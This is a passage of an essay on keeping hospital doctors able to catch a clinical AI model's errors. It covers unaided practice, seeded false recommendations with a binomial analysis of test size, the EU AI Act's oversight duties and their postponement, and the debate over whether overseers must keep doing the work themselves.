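Regulators have still had to set minimum amounts of practice. Under US aviation rules, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. US mammography rules require doctors to read at least 960 examinations over two years, and those who fall short must read some under supervision before they work alone again. Both rules require an amount of practice, not a level of performance, so the Polish doctors would easily have met a rule of this kind while their detection rate was falling.

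A hospital could set its own practice interval by testing its doctors after the course on the blood-thinner rule, a third of them at one month, a third at three months and a third at six. If the scores are still good at three months but poor at six, the doctors should practise at least every three months.

### A programme for ten doctors

Suppose ten doctors supervise the blood-thinner model. Every two weeks, each could judge ten past cases without seeing the model's advice, then find out what happened to the patients. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Past records make a good simulator for this decision because no patient is at risk. Some operators want the practice. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, they took over from the computer at night unless a manager was there to stop them.

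The practice has to be unaided because good results with AI can hide a lack of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one has learned anything. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), current data on AI use mostly show how workers apply the skills they already have, rather than whether they are gaining new ones.

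Someone also has to make sure that the doctors work without AI. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers could confirm that people were following the rules only by using screen recordings.

Unaided practice shows whether doctors can make the decision, but their main job is to catch the model's mistakes. The hospital can test whether they do this by deliberately mixing false recommendations, called seeded errors, in with the real ones. Similarly, airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI code that contained deliberate bugs, and reported that the exercise gave them practice in reading, tracing and repairing programs. These self-reports don't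 show that the exercise made anyone better at finding bugs.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The hospital should therefore tell the doctors that it seeds errors, and identify each one as soon as the doctor has decided, so that a doctor who has caught five seeded errors won't conclude that the model has become unreliable. The software must also stop any seeded recommendation that a doctor approves from reaching the pharmacy.

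Seeded errors go out of date when the model changes, because a new version may make different mistakes. Before installing an update, the hospital can run several hundred old cases through both versions and look for patients whose advice changed. If most of them have kidney disease, the doctors need new practice cases and a new test on kidney patients, even if they passed the last test a week ago.

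Ten doctors can cover more if they divide the subjects among them, but at least two should know each one. With 20 subjects, each doctor would take four:

20 × 2 / 10 = 4

Pairing each doctor with a different colleague for each subject is better than having the same two doctors share all four, because the hospital would lose four subjects at once if both left. A small group can easily lose knowledge that came from a machine. Because two doctors know each subject, the hospital can also give both the same case without telling them and compare their answers.

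### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the hospital considers doctors competent if they catch 90% of the model's errors, and wants to identify any who catch only 70%. Ordinary results won't identify them soon enough. Budzyń and colleagues had, on average, only about 42 unaided examinations per doctor from before the AI arrived and 34 from after, which they considered too few to judge individual doctors. Seeded errors are more informative because the hospital knows the right answer to each.

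If a doctor catches each error with probability p, the chance of catching exactly k out of n is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors from n. Adding this up for every passing score gives the chance of passing the test.

| Seeded errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 90% doctor fails | Chance that a 70% doctor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7.0% | 38.3% |
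| 20 | 17 | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| 30 | 25 | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| 40 | 33 | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Ten errors are far too few, because more than a third of the weak doctors would pass. Thirty is a reasonable choice, because the risks of passing a weak doctor and of failing a competent one are each below 8%.

The errors have to be mixed with sound recommendations, or the doctors could catch every error by rejecting everything. If one in five recommendations is false, a separate test with 30 errors needs 150 recommendations, which would take each doctor 25 hours at ten minutes each. Inserting the errors into ordinary work would add only 5 hours (30 × 10 minutes), because the doctor would have reviewed the other 120 recommendations anyway.

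Somebody also has to write convincing errors. If each takes an hour to write and check, one set takes 30 hours, and all ten doctors can use it as long as they don't discuss the answers. A round then takes 10 × 5 + 30 = 80 hours. Four rounds a year take 320 hours, or about four working days per doctor.

The score for catching errors must be read alongside the number of false alarms, because a doctor who rejects every recommendation will catch all 30 seeded errors. A second doctor should review any other rejected recommendation before it counts as a false alarm, because the model may have been wrong.

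Doctors who see a planted error in one of every five recommendations will probably also stay more alert than those who see a real error in one of every two hundred, so their test score may be higher than the rate at which they usually catch errors. The hospital could plant errors in only one of every fifty recommendations, but it would then need 1,500 recommendations to include 30 errors, and a doctor who reviews 30 a week would take nearly a year to finish. Thirty errors spread over four subjects also leave only seven or eight for each, which is too few to show that a doctor has become weak in one of them.

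After a doctor fails a round, the hospital could have a colleague co-sign the doctor's decisions, provide a refresher course, and set a new test of 30 errors. It would withdraw the doctor's authority only after a second failure in a row, and restore it when the doctor passes. Withdrawing authority after a single failure would be unfair to many good doctors, because a doctor who catches 90% of errors has about a 26% chance of failing at least one of four rounds in a year.

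Only about 0.5% of the doctors at 90% would fail two tests in a row by bad luck. About 85% of the doctors at 70% would fail both if the refresher didn't help them. Doctors who fail both should be retrained rather than dismissed, because the threat of dismissal would give doctors a strong reason to share the answers. Their partners in each subject can take over while they retrain.

### What European law requires

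Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into certain regulated products, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

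Neither duty applied in December 2026. The EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The law that postponed them, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. It lets the Commission limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for some regulated products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

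The duty that already applies is much weaker. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the July 2026 amendment, it has only required them to take measures to support the development of "AI literacy", and it explicitly does not require them to guarantee any individual's level. A hospital could probably comply by offering a suitable course without testing whether its doctors can catch an error.

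There is also no agreed way to show competence. Organisations that follow a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. By October 2026 the EU had published only one such standard for the Act, on quality management. The European standard on human oversight was still a draft, open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a finished standard on competence, but it is for professional AI ethicists. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has issued its own guideline on oversight for use until the European standards are ready.

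A hospital that starts now to record overseers' scores at catching deliberately planted errors would have about 20 months of evidence by August 2028. A regulator might still want something else, but these scores are better evidence of competence than a certificate of attendance.

### Doing the work or supervising it

People disagree about how much of this practice overseers need. On one view, they must stay able to do the work themselves, because people learn to recognise mistakes by making and correcting their own. If so, doctors who stop making decisions on their own will gradually catch fewer of the model's errors, even if they review its advice every day. The loss should be greatest for unfamiliar errors, since nobody can practise spotting those in advance.

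On the opposing view, overseers only need to know how to supervise tools that have proven reliable. An engineer who has forgotten long division can still notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too large. If this is right, doctors who keep practising how to check the model could catch as many errors as before, even if their unaided decisions get worse. Time spent on unaided work would then be mostly wasted.

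The programming experiments partly support both. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better, even when an agent had written it. That favours keeping the underlying skill, although stronger students may understand more for other reasons. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who learned to debug best had struggled with errors on their own. But the two highest scorers let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, which suggests that people may not always have to do the work to learn from it. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact syntax of code will matter less as AI tools spread.

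A hospital network could test the two views by randomly dividing its doctors into three groups, all of which would continue to supervise the model. The first group would also spend two hours a month assessing patients without it, the second would spend the same time looking for seeded errors, and the third would do nothing extra. After a year, all the doctors would take the same test, which would include types of error that no one had practised. If doing the work is essential, the first group should do best on the new types. If supervision is a skill of its own, the second group should do at least as well as the first.

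Which skills overseers need to keep probably depends on the task. People can rely on a proof that several independent programs have checked without being able to write its 17 million lines of Lean. The blood-thinner model has no such checker. No doctor ever found its pattern in blood tests unaided, so that part of the job involves no old skill to preserve. But doctors did know how to weigh the risk of a bleed against the risk of a stroke and how to notice that a recent infection had distorted a patient's results, and they could lose both abilities if the model always does this for them. For such cases, Bainbridge suggested having the computer decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. The hospital should keep having doctors practice unaided until an experiment shows that those who skip this practice catch just as many errors.
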